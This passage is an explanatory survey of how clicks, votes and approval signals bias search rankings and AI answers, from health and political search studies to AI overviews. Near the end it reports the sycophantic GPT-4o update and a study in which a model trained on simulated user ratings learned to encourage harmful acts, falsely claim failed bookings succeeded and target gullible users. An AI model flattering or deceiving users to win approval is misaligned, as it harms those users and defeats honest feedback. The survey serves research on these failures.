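The researchers did show that a model can learn how the words in a caption attract clicks. They started with the dynamic Bayesian network, a click model that separates attractiveness from satisfaction, and adjusted each result's attractiveness for the words in its caption. The adjusted model predicted clicks significantly better at the first four positions, and adjusting for medical words alone also improved its predictions. It is therefore a better model by Lehman's click-prediction test. An engine that ranked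 pages by its predictions would show more alarming captions, although the researchers wanted to use the same information to discount the clicks those captions attract.

### What was published, what people typed and what they clicked

Clicks are only one possible reason for a skewed results page. The web may contain too many pages that answer yes to a health question, because people are more likely to write about a remedy they believe in than about one that does nothing. The wording of a query can also favour some pages over others. Horvitz and colleagues point out that people usually ask "Can acid reflux cause back pain?" and rarely ask whether the two are unrelated. A page that mentions both conditions probably does so because its author thinks they are connected.

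These effects can build on each other. In this invented example, half the true answers are yes and half are no, and each effect multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.5.

| Stage | Odds of yes to no | Share that say yes |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Pages on the web | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Pages that match the query's wording | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Results after the engine learns from clicks | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

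The search results favoured yes 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the true answers, but clicks may not explain the whole gap. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* shows that both the engine and its searchers leaned towards yes, but this comparison can't show how much of the engine's lean came from the searchers.

White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, went further towards separating the influences. They took the true answers to questions about medical treatments from authoritative medical sources, and combined search logs with paid judgments of captions and pages. They also examined results far down the lists, which helps to distinguish what the engine has in its index from what it ranks first. The index was significantly biased, so even an engine that ignored clicks would have started from a skewed collection. Some ranking signals and query words also favoured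 biased results, and the results amplified biases already visible in people's searches.

Of these studies, the caption study best isolates what attracts a click, and White and Hassan's best isolates the effects of the index and the wording. None of them demonstrates the full loop, in which biased clicks change the ranking and the new ranking leads to more biased clicks. Completely separating the effects of clicks from those of the index may not be possible on the live web, because publishers can see which headlines bring them visitors. If alarming captions get more clicks, writers have a reason to produce more alarming pages, so clicks will affect the index too.

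### Ranking by the medical evidence

White and Horvitz suggest giving less weight to clicks that health anxiety probably caused. As a rough illustration, the click rate was 10.6% for captions that named no illness and 28.5% for those that named only a serious one. If alarm caused the whole difference, each click on an alarming caption should count as about 0.37 of a click (10.6 divided by 28.5).

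A rule this simple would be dangerous because it would push down a page telling people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, which some of them need to do. White and Horvitz would also consider how often the symptom indicates the illness, and discount the click only when this is rare. That would keep pages about common emergencies from being pushed down, but a rare illness can still be worth ruling out. The engine could keep a page about such an illness near the top and show the probability of the illness beside it, so that people don't mistake a precaution for a diagnosis.

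Horvitz and colleagues propose several other repairs in their patent application:

- The engine could replace a result with a similar page whose caption is less alarming.
- It could mark results that disagree with an authoritative source.
- It could show two lists, one giving more weight to popularity and the other to accuracy.

An engine that tests such repairs by counting clicks may well reject them if people click the calmer caption less often, even when it leaves them better informed. Relevance labels won't necessarily prevent this, because the judges in the caption study saw little difference in relevance between the results that people preferred and those they passed over. The engine needs a measure of accuracy that can take priority over both clicks and relevance labels, much as Google needed evidence of reliability to repair its results about the Holocaust.

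Checking results against medical fact also requires someone to establish the facts for millions of questions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search*, Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a model that estimates whether a treatment works from the opinions in medical papers and signs of each paper's impact. They report that it was less prone to bias than people were. Using researchers' conclusions instead of searchers' preferences is a clear improvement for medical questions, but some of the same difficulties remain. Journals have generally been more likely to publish trials that found an effect than trials that found none, and an influential paper can be wrong.

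Cochrane's reviewers often conclude that the evidence is too weak to decide whether a treatment works. A page that says such a treatment works is overconfident, but nobody has shown that the claim is false, so a search engine would be wrong to count it as false.

### A results page from 2012

The caption study covers one engine, Bing, in one country in the spring of 2012, and its cursor data cover only people who used a mouse. Its estimates shouldn't be read as current. Engines have since become much better at understanding text, which should make them less dependent on clicks to choose between medical pages. The attraction of alarming words is less likely to have disappeared, because it depends on the people searching.

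Many searches now begin with an AI-written summary, and someone who reads only that may never choose between captions. An alarming sentence in the summary could still lead them, for example, to search for the illness it names, and the engine would log that search.

White's method would still work for these pages. Researchers could put yes-or-no questions to a search engine and compare the summary and the top links with physicians' answers. The questions would need a balance of yes and no as their true answers, because if 80% were yes, a summary that was always yes would score 80%. Outsiders can run this test, but to find out whether clicks made the answers better or worse, they would also need the engine's log and a version of its ranking trained without clicks.

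## Political and news searches: what people are shown and what they choose

In the health studies, researchers could compare search results with medical evidence, but many political questions have no agreed answer, because people disagree about what they want as well as about the facts. Researchers have therefore asked whether people's politics affect the results they see and choose and, in separate studies, whether those results then affect their politics.

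### What Google showed and what people opened

If a search engine learned what each person liked and ranked the news to match, Democrats and Republicans would see different results. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which studied American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension that saved every Google results page they saw. The researchers also collected records of the sites the volunteers visited.

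This allowed the researchers to measure three things:

- exposure, meaning the links on the results pages that a person saw
- follows, meaning the links that the person visited within about a minute of seeing them
- overall engagement, meaning everything the person visited, through Google or not

Most earlier studies of search used only click records or estimated exposure by running automated searches. The new exposure data covered 105,327 results pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. *Nature* published the study in 2023 with smaller samples of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University. The figures below come from the 2022 preprint.

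Each news site had a score based on who shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats shared it to 1 if only Republicans did. The "partisan gap" in the table is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats. The last two columns show how much unreliable news the average participant encountered, meaning news from sites listed as having poor editorial standards.

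| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The 2020 gap in exposure is roughly the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, which is very small. The gap in overall engagement that year equals the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. (For exposure, the unreliable-news figure is the share of results pages with at least one unreliable site, so it isn't strictly comparable with the figures below it.)

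People can only follow links they have seen, so the difference between the first two rows mostly reflects their own choices. Strong partisans on both sides saw similar news, but the news they opened differed more. After the researchers controlled for query wording, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning sites than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in what they followed, although they read more left-leaning news overall.

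The finding is evidence against the simple claim that Google's ranking mirrors what each person is drawn to. If the ranking did, the gap in exposure should have been close to the gap in follows. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that Google was showing polarizing content "evenly among users with different political views".

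Search may even widen the range of news people read. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how politically mixed each news site's visitors were, using their positions on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The variance of these positions averaged 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for other visits. Part of this difference may arise because loyal readers go directly to a site they already agree with, while searchers are more likely to be unfamiliar with it.

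### What the averages may hide

Comparing Democrats with Republicans can reveal a ranking that adapts to each group, but not a popularity ranking that everyone shares. If 70% of the clicks for a query go to one partisan site and the engine moves that site to the top for everybody, both groups see the same page, so the gap in exposure is zero even though clicks alone decided the order. The figures for unreliable news are some evidence against such a ranking, at least in 2020, when unreliable sites were much rarer in people's results than in their follows. But Google could have learned from clicks and then used other signals to push unreliable sites down, roughly as Lehman planned.

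Averages over users also hide the heaviest readers. In 2020, 7.2% of participants accounted for 90% of the follows to unreliable news. That is about 33 people, so a few unusual volunteers could have changed the result considerably. Exposure was less concentrated, with about a quarter of participants accounting for 90% of it. Measured by overall engagement, the heaviest readers of unreliable news tended to be older and to call themselves strong Republicans.

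The scores apply to whole sites, so they miss a slanted article in a generally balanced newspaper. The extension worked only on desktop computers and collected only the first page of results. The people who agreed to install it may also differ from those who refused. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online behaviour at the University of Rome La Sapienza, called the study well designed but warned against applying its findings to social media or to periods without an election.

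Differences in exposure largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's demographics and the words they typed. This is the right adjustment for testing whether Google shows partisans different results for the same query. But people's beliefs may influence the words they type, in which case the adjustment removes one of the ways beliefs affect what people see.

### Questions that contain their own answer

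After the American presidential election of November 2020, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" rather than the same phrases about Biden. The correlation with the Republican vote share was 0.53 across the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Leung and Urminsky (2025) use this as an introductory example in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. The example compares states rather than individuals, so they also ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total.

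They hypothesize that people word their queries in ways that fit what they already believe, perhaps without meaning to, and that an engine tuned to find relevant pages then returns results that match the wording. The engine needs no information about the person for either step.

To test the first step, the researchers asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics and for a query they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. To test the second step, they randomly assigned other people to search Google for one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked what they believed.

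| Topic | Queries that leaned one way | Correlation between belief and query | Difference in beliefs after opposite searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

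The last column gives the difference between the two groups' average beliefs in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The wording of the queries alone doesn't seem to explain these differences. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 251 people identical results under different caffeine queries and found no significant difference in their beliefs afterwards.

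Opposite queries can lead to quite different beliefs, but most people don't write such one-sided queries. The correlation between people's beliefs and how their queries lean was 0.24, so beliefs account for about 6% of the variation. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, perhaps because they cared more about the answer. Only 8% of those people said they had written their query to confirm what they believed.

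Researchers asked 751 people what they thought about caffeine, had them search, and asked again. Half used their own queries and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among those who used their own queries, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced one. The slant of people's own queries accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. Beliefs therefore lasted mostly for other reasons, which isn't surprising after a single search.

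The effect also appeared with AI tools. People who read ChatGPT's replies to opposite queries about gas prices, crime or nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. A similar effect appeared for caffeine with a version of Bing that used GPT-4, although that version sometimes broadened a query by itself, for example by changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons".

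### Broadening the results

Leung and Urminsky first tried to get people to correct for narrow queries themselves. In a study of 130 people, asking them to search a second time didn't help. But asking people beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their view cut the difference between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

The researchers then built a search engine that could quietly change the results. In one study, 770 people looked up how age affects thinking, an important political question in 2024 because of Joe Biden's age. Some got Google's results for their own query, while others got a mixture, with some results saying that thinking improves with age and others that it declines. Those who got the mixture viewed ageing more favourably afterwards, averaging 3.88 against 3.28. The effect was nearly the same with chatbots. People averaged 3.98 with one instructed to give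 several perspectives, against 3.40 with one instructed to give the most relevant answer.

People rated the broader results and answers about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones. This is better evidence about their needs than clicks would be, because the researchers asked them directly. Broadening could still have drawbacks, since someone searching in a hurry may have less patience than a paid participant. Leung and Urminsky point out that someone looking for the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need to know its height.

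The studies didn't test whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so a change in belief isn't necessarily an improvement. For a question such as where Barack Obama was born, adding results from the "other side" would show false claims to people who might otherwise have avoided them. Broadening search results makes most sense when the added results contain good evidence.

The wording of queries could also affect what an engine learns. If an engine counts clicks separately for each query, as Google's Navboost does, the clicks on results for "nuclear energy is good" will probably come mostly from people who like nuclear energy. Supporters and opponents could then end up with separate rankings even without personalisation, as they do in Germano and Sobbrio's model of personalised search. Leung and Urminsky didn't test this, because their participants searched only once and their searches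 didn't retrain the engine.

### Changing the order of election results

The other half of the loop is how rankings affect beliefs. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described five experiments on this in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) later attached to testimony for the U.S. Senate. They called the influence of biased rankings the search engine manipulation effect. Robertson also led the browser study.

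In four of the experiments, Americans answered questions about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They were unfamiliar with the election, according to Communications of the ACM. The fifth experiment involved 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election.

The design is easiest to see in a later experiment on the 2015 British election, which followed the same general procedure. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran it as follows:

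1. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said how they would vote.
2. They had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation search engine with 30 real web pages, six to a screen. They couldn't change the query.
3. For one group, the 15 pages that favoured Cameron came first, starting with the most favourable. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw the two sides alternate.
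4. Participants said again how they would vote.

Every group could read the same 30 pages, so random assignment makes their order the likely cause of any difference. The researchers measured the increase in votes for whichever candidate the ranking favoured:

shift = (votes after − votes before) / votes before

For example, if support for the favoured candidate rises from 50 to 70 people in a group of 100, the shift is 40%, although only 20 of the 100 have changed sides.

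The first four experiments gave shifts of 37% to 63%, and the British one gave 39%. Few people complained of bias unprompted. The 8% who did in the British experiment moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others, perhaps because they read the results more closely.

Participants spent most of their time on the pages near the top, so the shift could come from what they read there rather than from blind trust in high positions, which the Cornell experiments suggested. Someone who knows almost nothing about two politicians and reads four articles praising one of them has a reason to prefer that one, though she may be wrong to assume that those articles are a fair sample.

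### How much of the shift would survive a real election?

The Indian experiment is the best guide because its participants were real voters during a campaign. Its shift was 10.6%, much smaller than in the other experiments. For each candidate, the next table counts only votes from the group whose ranking favoured that candidate.

| Candidate the ranking favoured | Votes before searching | Votes after searching | Shift |
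|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Gandhi | 115 | 144 | 25% |
| Arvind Kejriwal | 183 | 199 | 9% |
| Narendra Modi | 430 | 462 | 7% |
| All three | 728 | 805 | 10.6% |

One search produced a net gain of 77 votes among 2,150 people, or 3.6 in every 100. The gain was statistically significant.

Epstein and Robertson also give a higher figure of 19.8%, which leaves out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a company could avoid showing biased rankings to people who react against them. But the 10.6% figure is safer, because leaving these people out would produce a shift even if the ranking had no effect. If 56 people had moved each way by chance, dropping those who moved away would turn a true shift of zero into one of 8%.

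The effect may have been smaller in India because voters there were more familiar with the candidates, but the evidence for this is mixed. Indian voters who knew little about the candidates shifted by 13.7% and those who knew more by 10.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments also differed in country, candidates and number of parties.

The rankings in the experiments were also extreme. In the British experiment, the two opposing rankings differed in bias by 57% of the rating scale's range. In the browser study, the gap between the news that strong Democrats and strong Republicans saw on Google was 2% to 3% of its scale's range. The scales measure different things, since one rates pages and the other scores websites, but real partisans clearly saw far more similar results than the participants in the experiments did. The findings don't conflict, because the experiments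 tested what a very biased ranking could do and the browser study measured what Google's rankings looked like on average.

To estimate the effect on an election, Epstein and Robertson multiply the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the shift. If these are 80%, 10% and 25%, a biased engine could overturn a margin of 2%. With the Indian shift of 10.6%, that margin falls to about 0.8%. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* objects that the calculation assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. Voters also hear from friends, broadcasters and the campaigns.

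The original experiments also don't show whether the change lasts, because participants voted immediately after searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that it might fade within hours, but suspect that repeated exposure would strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* supports their suspicion, reporting larger shifts after several exposures to similar bias, but the effect could still fade once the exposures stop.

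The basic result has held up in further tests. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* found a shift of 44% among 208 people who saw biased results in the usual format. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites 15 works as full or partial replications. The British experiment wasn't independent, since both original researchers took part, and it kept the main features that critics object to. About 86% of its participants were in the United States.

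It tested some remedies. A banner warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift from 39% to 22%, and adding a label to each result reduced it to 14%. Alternating the two sides' pages eliminated the effect. Such an equal-time rule is practical with two candidates and 30 pages that people have already rated, but it would be much harder to apply to a race with 12 candidates or to a question on which one side is wrong.

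### Joining the two halves

Epstein and Robertson suggest that search rankings and voters' support for a candidate could reinforce each other in a "digital bandwagon effect". As a candidate gained supporters, their interest would move favourable pages up the rankings, and those pages would attract more supporters. They built a mathematical model of this effect but called it "highly conjectural" and said it could not be verified at the time.

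The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. The effect of rankings on beliefs has the strongest causal support because it was tested with random assignment, though its size in real elections is uncertain. The link from beliefs to queries appears repeatedly but is weak. The link from politics to choices among results is clear for strong Republicans and less clear for strong Democrats, and the evidence for it is observational. The link from political clicks back to the ranking is the least certain. Lehman's testimony establishes that Google uses clicks in ranking, but none of these political studies measured how much clicks move a page about a candidate.

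None of them follows one population round the whole loop either, and the strength of the loop depends on all the links together. Suppose each new supporter leads, through clicks and a higher ranking, to *g* further supporters. Each of those leads to *g* more, so if *g* is below 1, one initial supporter eventually becomes

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.1, ten new supporters become about 11. If it is 0.5, they become 20, and if it is 1 or more, support keeps growing until something else stops it. Because *g* is the product of the links' strengths, it can be small even when every link is real. Three links that each pass on half of the effect give a *g* of 0.125, which turns ten new supporters into just over 11.

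The published numbers aren't enough to estimate *g*, because they come from different people and different units. A search company could estimate it by randomly choosing some political queries and not training the ranking on new clicks from them, while training on clicks from the others as usual. Researchers would then compare how the two sets of rankings changed over several months, and survey the same searchers about their beliefs before and after. Voters would need to know about the experiment and agree to it, and outside researchers would need to check that the company wasn't favouring anyone.

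## AI answers in search: votes, approval buttons and return visits

The records described so far depend mostly on people choosing between results. Many search engines now write an answer above the links, which gives people less need to choose one. Suppose the woman with the spider types her question into one of these engines. The answer says that cellar spiders are harmless to people and links to two sources. She reads it and puts her phone down without opening either. In her original search, the engine recorded two clicks, a quick return and a scroll. Now it has only the query, the answer and how long the answer was on her screen.

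### What the engine can still record

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, compare the two kinds of search. An ordinary engine learns from people's reactions to each page. An engine that writes answers typically works like this:

1. It splits a complicated question into smaller ones.
2. It looks for passages that might answer each of them, often single paragraphs instead of whole pages.
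3. A language model combines the passages into one answer, sometimes with links to the sources.
4. The person reacts to the answer as a whole, if she reacts at all.

If a user presses a thumbs-down button, the engine may have misunderstood the question, found a bad source or summarised a good one badly. The button doesn't show which of these happened, so engineers don't know what to fix. Dai and colleagues argue that this breaks the feedback cycle that improved ordinary search. They explain why the old signals get weaker, but don't measure how many clicks disappear.

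The engine can still log some behaviour, and it can ask for opinions. All of these signals have at least two readings.

| What she does after reading the answer | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The answer settled the matter | She didn't believe it and gave up |
| Opens a cited page for two minutes | The answer made her curious | The answer left out what she needed |
| Asks a follow-up question about bites | She found the first answer useful | The first answer was incomplete |
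| Presses thumbs-up | The answer was right | The answer was what she hoped to hear |
| Comes back the next evening | She likes the service | She is still worried |

A thumbs-up on an AI answer is explicit feedback, because the user means it as a judgment. But she can judge only what she can see, and she asked because she didn't know the answer.

### From votes to a preference model

Votes between two answers are probably the easiest of these signals to train on. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns them into scores:

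P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of A and B. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), the same formula used to compare the museum's page with the venomous-spider page. The result therefore depends only on the difference between the scores.

Suppose assistant A wins 60 of 100 votes against assistant B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A score difference of log(60/40), or 0.41, reproduces each result. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 0.81. The model predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, although nobody has compared them. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that every vote measures the same quality. If A beats B because it is more accurate, B beats C because it is shorter, and C beats A because it is friendlier, no set of scores can fit all three results.

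To train an assistant, a company also needs scores for answers that nobody has voted on. A language model can read a question and an answer and produce a score. Training on past votes adjusts the scores as it did for the two spider pages, with larger adjustments for more surprising votes. If the model had given the winner a 60% chance, the adjustment is proportional to 0.4. If it had given the winner a 95% chance, the adjustment is proportional to only 0.05.

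This is a preference model, which AI companies usually call a reward model when they use it for training. The assistant writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The assistant can therefore learn to write whatever scores highly, whereas a ranking system can promote an alarming title only if somebody has already written it.

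### Search Arena

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on answers from language models that search the web. From 18 March to 8 May 2025, visitors to their website asked whatever they liked and saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, in random order. The researchers gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the users' questions were requests for a simple fact.

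The researchers then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. The last column below shows the chance of winning, calculated from their coefficients, for an answer one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal. The units are normalised differences, so one unit doesn't mean one citation.

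| The answer has more of this | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

People favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. A reader who doesn't open the cited page sees a link in both cases. Some of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the subject, and in other cases the answer claimed slightly more than the page did.

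Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Models that cite more may also write better answers for other reasons, and a language model's labels can be wrong. A direct test would show people the same answer with and without the irrelevant links.

People have some reason to prefer answers with more citations, since a writer who names sources has often done more work. But when a company trains on their votes, the preference model rewards links whether or not they support the claims. Because adding a link is easier than finding a good source, citations would then become a worse guide to quality than they were when people voted.

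The votes also help show what people needed. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and when the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that encyclopedia articles were often too broad or too old for the question. In a separate test, they compared one model with and without web search and hid the citations. People showed no clear preference overall, but they preferred the searching version for factual questions, so they can recognise some of the benefit of searching without seeing any links.

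Three experts also judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The disagreements don't necessarily mean that users voted carelessly, because the experts, like search raters, had to guess what the user wanted.

### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

Most people who read an AI answer in a search engine don't vote on it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried to infer from behaviour how satisfied people were with AI overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results. The researchers, from Renmin University and Baidu, used two sets of data:

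- In a laboratory study, 31 people did search tasks and rated the overview after each query, giving 554 ratings.
- A search company that the paper doesn't name supplied 6,589 queries from about 5,400 of its users, who had rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up questionnaire.

They needed a new method because the 30-second rule is ambiguous when used to judge the overview. If someone reads the overview and then spends two minutes on the museum's page, the visit is a good sign for the museum. But it could mean that the overview left something out or that it made the reader curious about spiders.

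The STaRS system gives a language model the query, the overview, the person's actions and the text of the results they saw or clicked. The model first interprets each action as a good, bad or neutral sign, then predicts the rating. During training, it receives one reward for predicting the rating correctly and another for interpreting the important actions the same way as a larger language model. The researchers kept the larger model's interpretations only if they had led to the right rating.

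One person searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 43 seconds, and then searched for a colour scheme for a two-column poster. STaRS interpreted the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was too wordy, and the new query as a sign that the person had adopted the overview's advice about columns. A version without the extra training reward interpreted the viewing time as praise and the new query as a complaint. The person had in fact ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted". Kuaishou's reward formula gives zero whenever a related query follows, so it could also have wrongly counted the second query against the overview.

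This table shows some of the results for 1,318 of the company's queries that the researchers kept for testing.

| Method | Correlation with people's ratings | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TruLens groundedness, a score for how well sources support an answer | 0.03 | 1.87 |
| TruLens answer relevance | 0.32 | 1.49 |
| A fixed rule about dwell time | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Decision trees using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
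| STaRS | 0.46 | 1.08 |

Behaviour helps predict ratings, but even the best method explains only about a fifth of the variation in them (0.46 squared), and its predictions are off by more than a point on average. These predictions are more useful for comparing two versions of an overview across thousands of people than for deciding whether one person was satisfied.

The first row is more worrying because people's satisfaction was almost unrelated to whether sources supported the answer, at least as software measures support. Two other automatic measures of source support had correlations with satisfaction of about 0.04. This could be partly because the scores hardly varied. Judging by its precision and recall, the TruLens groundedness score put nearly all the overviews in one of its five classes. But the TruLens relevance score varied just as little and still had a correlation of 0.32.

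Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the systems that write overviews. If satisfaction with an overview really has little to do with whether sources support its claims, that reward would barely discourage unsupported ones. An engine could combine the reward with a separate check of each claim, as Miroyan and colleagues suggest doing with votes.

### The GPT-4o update

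The studies of citations and overviews concern search products, but the evidence about training on approval comes mostly from general chatbots, which people use for advice, homework and company as well as for looking things up. The training methods are similar, so a search product could fail in the same way. However, a system has less opportunity to flatter someone checking a museum's opening hours than someone who talks to it every night.

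On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It has not published the weight given to each reward, but an example with invented numbers can show how an extra reward can change which answer scores highest.

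| Answer | Main reward | Users' approval | Total if approval has weight 0.3 | Total if approval has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

Training favours honesty at the lower weight but flattery above a weight of 0.5, even though the main reward hasn't changed. Two changes that each add a little weight could look harmless separately but together push the total above 0.5. This would fit OpenAI's statement that each change had seemed beneficial individually.

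Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

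By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and was simpler. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second account, it attributed the flattery to several changes and called this an early assessment. Neither account describes a version trained the same way but without the reward based on thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

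### Did return visits help to choose the version?

In November 2025, *The New York Times* published a longer account, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Some users then tried those versions. The most successful was a version employees called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

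The newspaper's account of the testers' doubts is more specific than OpenAI's. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

According to the article, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, and performance figures outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI's second account doesn't mention return visits, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its user tests measure. So these accounts give fairly good evidence that return visits counted in favour of HH, but none that they were used as a reward during training, as thumbs ratings were.

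If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one that brings the most people back, return visits shape the product even though no version was trained on them.

An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the measure, telling the newspaper that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people can also return out of habit or worry, a weakness shared by Bing's and Yahoo's work on loyalty. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it's a reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

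Once everybody had HH, its most vocal users complained immediately. They may have differed from the people in the test, or may have noticed a problem over several conversations that wasn't obvious in one. Someone can enjoy a compliment and press thumbs-up, then later notice that the chatbot praises everything.

The withdrawal didn't solve the whole problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

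### Models trained on simulated users

The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT for everybody. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already tested whether a model might behave badly only with people who reward it for doing so, which would be less visible.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the model talked to thousands of simulated users and they rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and then repeated the process with the new model. The conversations came from four situations:

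| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants a therapist's approval for something harmful, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

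At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users do so. They called these users "gameable" and gave them backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other users had backgrounds suggesting independence and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

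Such a small group is enough because a model can raise its average approval by giving harmful replies only to the users in that group. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply gains half a point of approval from a gameable user and loses half a point from anyone else. Giving harmful replies to everybody would change the average by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5, a loss of 0.48. Giving them only to gameable users would raise it by 0.01. Training can find even this tiny gain if nothing in the reward offsets it and the conversation contains clues about which users are gameable.

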